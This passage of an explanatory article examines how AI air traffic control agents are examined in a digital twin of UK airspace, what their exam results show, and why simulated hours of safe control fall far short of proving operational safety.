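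4. It tries a solution from a ranked list for that kind of conflict, changing only the part of the plan that caused the problem.
5. It simulates the whole sector again. If conflicts remain, it tries to solve the next one, and if that fails, it goes back and tries another solution for the previous one.
6. It accepts the first plan without conflicts and sends each clearance when a stated condition is met, for example when two aircraft have passed each other.

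The search can make at most three changes in a row. If it finds no safe plan, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human. Taken literally, this limit means the search would fail on four unrelated conflicts even if each had an easy solution. Kent and colleagues note that the limit could be higher, but a deeper search takes longer. Simulating one hour at 50 times real time takes 72 seconds, so Mallard would need a much faster predictor to repeat its cycle every few seconds. Running several simulations in parallel, as they propose, would help when there are many solutions to try.

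Controllers who reviewed example scenarios found Mallard's reasoning broadly familiar. Mallard has resolved conflicts in a few simple exercises but has not yet taken the full exam.

### What the exam covers

NATS trainees start with a five-month course in which they control simulated traffic in a fictional sector, Medway. UK regulations determine what they must learn. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the Bluebird team adapted the practical part of the course for AI agents. The full course assesses six competencies. The team left out one, human factors, which includes resilience after a mistake, and divided 64 criteria among the other five.

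| Competency | In scope | Partly in scope | Out of scope | Examples of what the agents did not have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7 | 0 | 1 | Tell pilots about nearby traffic |
| Planning | 10 | 0 | 2 | Keep flight records up to date |
| Controlling | 19 | 1 | 6 | Verify an aircraft's identity; handle aircraft without a transponder |
| Coordination | 2 | 2 | 4 | Solve a conflict by agreement with another sector |
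| Communication | 1 | 0 | 9 | Speak clearly; check pilots' readbacks |

The criteria partly in scope concern wind, which the researchers can switch off, and coordination with other sectors, for which the exercises fix the agreements in advance. The agents send text through a software interface, and the twin allows several transmissions at once, whereas a radio frequency carries only one at a time. The exam therefore removes the problem of overlapping transmissions, which kept someone from hearing important information in both collisions described earlier.

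Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises. Instructors watched, graded each competency on a four-point scale, and gave written reasons. A certified assessor then considered all the reports and rated each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be rated satisfactory in every competency to pass.

Carvell and colleagues also checked whether the instructors graded consistently. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. This is far better than chance, but two instructors could still disagree about a particular run. The instructors agreed about as closely on the agents' runs as on the trainees'.

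### Results in January and August 2025

| Agent and round | Rated satisfactory | Rated unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well in coordination because its algorithm requires every plan to meet the agreed exit. Its efficient but irregular routes fitted less well with the techniques instructors teach. In January, Hawk missed three exit levels, one by so much that two other sectors became involved. Its developers then changed its rules so that it detected conflicts and moved aircraft into position earlier, and in August every aircraft reached its exit level.

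Part of this improvement may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues mention only three exam exercises, so the second round probably reused the first round's exercises, and the developers had read the assessor's comments between rounds. According to Keane and colleagues, trainees can receive any of 12 versions, so another round could use new exercises.

### Separation kept but not ensured

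Both agents were unsatisfactory in safety, although the assessor reported no loss of separation for either. NATS teaches controllers to *ensure* separation, which means giving clearances that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows and the forecast is wrong.

Suppose an aircraft at flight level 300 has to climb above another cruising at flight level 330, and the two will be less than 5 miles apart in two and a half minutes. The first must climb 4,000 feet to be safely above the second. At 2,000 feet per minute this takes two minutes, so a direct climb seems safe. At 1,500 feet per minute, it is only 750 feet above the other when they come within the 5-mile minimum. A controller who clears it only to flight level 320 until the two have passed keeps them at least 1,000 feet apart at any climb rate.

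The assessor's comments on Hawk list six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance. A count of actual losses of separation would have missed all seven. The twin automatically checks for ensured separation by widening the margins around each forecast and assuming no further instructions. Failures to ensure separation are more frequent than losses, so this check lets developers measure progress with far fewer hours of traffic.

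### What a pass would prove

A trainee who passes this exam still cannot control real traffic and only moves on to more advanced training. If Hawk's safety had been satisfactory, Hawk would have reached the same early stage, but on a reduced syllabus.

An examiner can learn a lot about a trainee from ninety minutes of traffic because people bring general abilities to the task. A trainee who handles three exercises well probably also understands a worried pilot, notices when an aircraft is not following its clearance, and asks for help when something makes no sense, so examiners don't need to test each of these separately. They can't assume the same of Hawk, which may handle crossing traffic well but have no rule for an aircraft with a pressurisation failure.

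The agent has other advantages as an examination candidate. Developers can run the same version through thousands of exercises, repeat one with a single change, or cut off its radar data at a critical moment. Researchers can also use a large language model to generate new traffic from a written description, although they still have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand. A sensible examination for agents would therefore keep the instructors, who can judge technique, and add a much larger set of automatic tests of abilities that examiners take for granted in people.

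### What 300 hours without a loss can show

Suppose an agent controls a simulated sector for 300 hours without losing separation. The calculation used earlier for tests without a failure also applies to hours of operation. If losses occur independently at a constant average rate, *T* hours without one give a 95 per cent upper limit of about 3/*T* losses per hour (the rule of three). For 300 hours, the limit is 0.01 per hour, or one loss every 100 hours. The test therefore does not rule out a loss about every six days in a sector open 16 hours a day. For an exam of one and a half hours, the limit is two losses per hour.

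Safety targets are much stricter. EUROCONTROL's safety requirement ESARR 4, from 2001, set a maximum of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour to which air traffic management directly contributes. If the sector contains 12 aircraft on average, the 300 hours amount to 3,600 flight hours, and the upper limit becomes 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ losses of separation per flight hour. Most losses of separation don't lead to accidents, but at that rate the agent would meet the target only if no more than about one in 54,000 did. At that ratio, the agent alone would use up the whole allowance for air traffic management, which also has to cover failures of radar, radios and people.

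Showing directly that an agent meets the target would take about 194 million flight hours without an accident, equivalent to 16 million hours in this sector. No real-world trial could last that long. But 1,000 copies of the twin running at 50 times real time could simulate this in about two weeks, so computing power is not the main obstacle.

The count must also restart whenever developers change the agent. If they fix a fault and repeat the same exercises, a clean result mostly shows that they fixed that fault.

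### Why simulated hours are not operational hours

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the rate of losses of separation in the simulation, but it doesn't account for dangers that the simulation leaves out. Suppose that in real traffic a misheard readback would lead the agent into a loss of separation once every 2,000 hours. If the twin's pilots always read back correctly, the agent could run for 16 million hours without revealing the problem. A few hundred hours with simulated pilots who make mistakes would be more informative.

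The training and test data also exclude emergencies and military and police aircraft, all of which a controller may have to handle. Traffic in the neighbouring sectors is a replay, so it does not react to the agent. If the agent sends three aircraft towards the same exit at once, no neighbouring controller can refuse them unless researchers ask a person to control that sector too.

Mallard has a further problem because it uses the twin to check its plans. If the twin predicts that heavy aircraft climb faster than they really do, Mallard will accept unsafe plans, and those plans will also appear safe when tested in the same twin. Testing Mallard in an independent simulator, or against recorded flights that were not used to train the model, could expose the error.

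Simulated hours are also weaker evidence if the exercises are similar. Pepper and colleagues planned to release an open-source version of the twin in April 2026. Other researchers could use it to design tests that the agents' developers had not thought of.

### One agent in four roles

Keane and colleagues place the Bluebird agents between EASA's Levels 2 and 3, because the agents select and carry out actions while a human may be able to override them. They class the digital twin's trajectory predictions as Level 1A. The level of an agent in service would depend on its role.

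| Role | What the agent does | Likely EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for controllers in airspace planning | Controls simulated traffic so that planners can compare designs | 1A |
| Adviser | Proposes clearances that the controller gives | 1B |
| Supervised partner | Sends clearances while the controller monitors and can intervene | 2A with fixed tasks, 2B if the division can change |
| Alone | Controls the sector, with a person available only after an alert or not at all | 3A or 3B |

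These grades assume that EASA's scale applies. Hawk follows fixed rules, so it would fall under the proposed Issue 03 but not Issue 02. In the UK, the Civil Aviation Authority makes the decision, and Keane and colleagues expect its guidance to be similar to EASA's.

The exam tests an agent that controls a sector alone, but Kent and colleagues intend Mallard to support controllers. They propose a display that shows its planned trajectories and offers clearances for the controller to review and issue, which would be Level 1B. A pass would give some reassurance about that role, but not enough, because an adviser also has to be easy to check and only a trial with controllers can show whether they notice its mistakes. An agent that occasionally fails to ensure separation may already be useful for airspace planning, where its mistakes harm no one and planners can later test promising designs with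 human controllers.

### Beside live traffic

Pepper and colleagues consider live deployment beyond the scope of their work, but the project aims to run what Keane and colleagues call the world's first live shadow trial of a sector. The agent would receive live radar and flight data and decide what to do, but its instructions would not reach any aircraft. When Keane and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, the twin already had access to a live feed, but the trial was still a plan.

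A shadow trial would expose the agent to late data, unusual requests and real weather forecasts. Software could monitor whether the traffic stayed within the conditions the developers built the twin for, and warn the agent when the twin's predictions were no longer reliable. A 300-hour trial would take about 19 days in a sector open 16 hours a day.

Those hours would still not count as 300 hours of safe control. If the agent proposes turning one aircraft but the human controller tells another to climb instead, the real traffic follows the controller's plan from then on. If the researchers then reset the agent to the real traffic, they can judge each of its decisions but not the combined effect of a series of them. If they let the twin continue with the agent's plan, they can see that effect, but only in simulation. A trial could do both, and ask controllers who don't know which plan came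 from the agent to judge whether each plan ensured separation.
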